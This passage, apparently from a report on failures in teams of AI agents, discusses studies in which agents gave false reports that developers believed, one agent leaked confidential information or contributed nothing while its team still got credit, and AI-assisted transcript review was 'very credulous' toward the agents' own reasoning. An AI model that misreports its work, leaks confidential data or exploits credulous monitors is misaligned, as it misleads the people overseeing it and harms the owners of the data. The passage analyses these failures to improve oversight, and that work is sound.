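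The failures that remain may be the ones people are least likely to notice. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the problems as the total fell. Both could still have become less common. For example, if the overall rate of problems halved while false reports rose from 20% to 25% of them, the rate of false reports would fall by more than a third. But the study counts only problems that a developer noticed and complained about. It leaves out false reports that developers believed, so complaints could have fallen partly because false reports became more convincing.

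Scoring the final product can miss the same problems. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a team could get credit for a correct result while one of its agents leaked confidential information or contributed nothing. The OpenAI investigators had a similar problem when they used AI models to help read the agents' transcripts. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist said the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. A reviewing agent in a software team does much the same job, but it has less time and usually has no reason to be suspicious.

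The two views are compatible, since they mostly concern different failures. Stronger models have clearly become better at refusing openly harmful requests. There is much less evidence that they check one another's claims, and the October 2026 runs suggest that they still don't unless made to. Shekkizhar and colleagues could identify false claims because they had logs from every agent's machine. The owner of a ChatDev-style team can keep such logs too, since all the agents run in one place, but a company whose agent deals with another company's agent will normally have only its own agent's logs.
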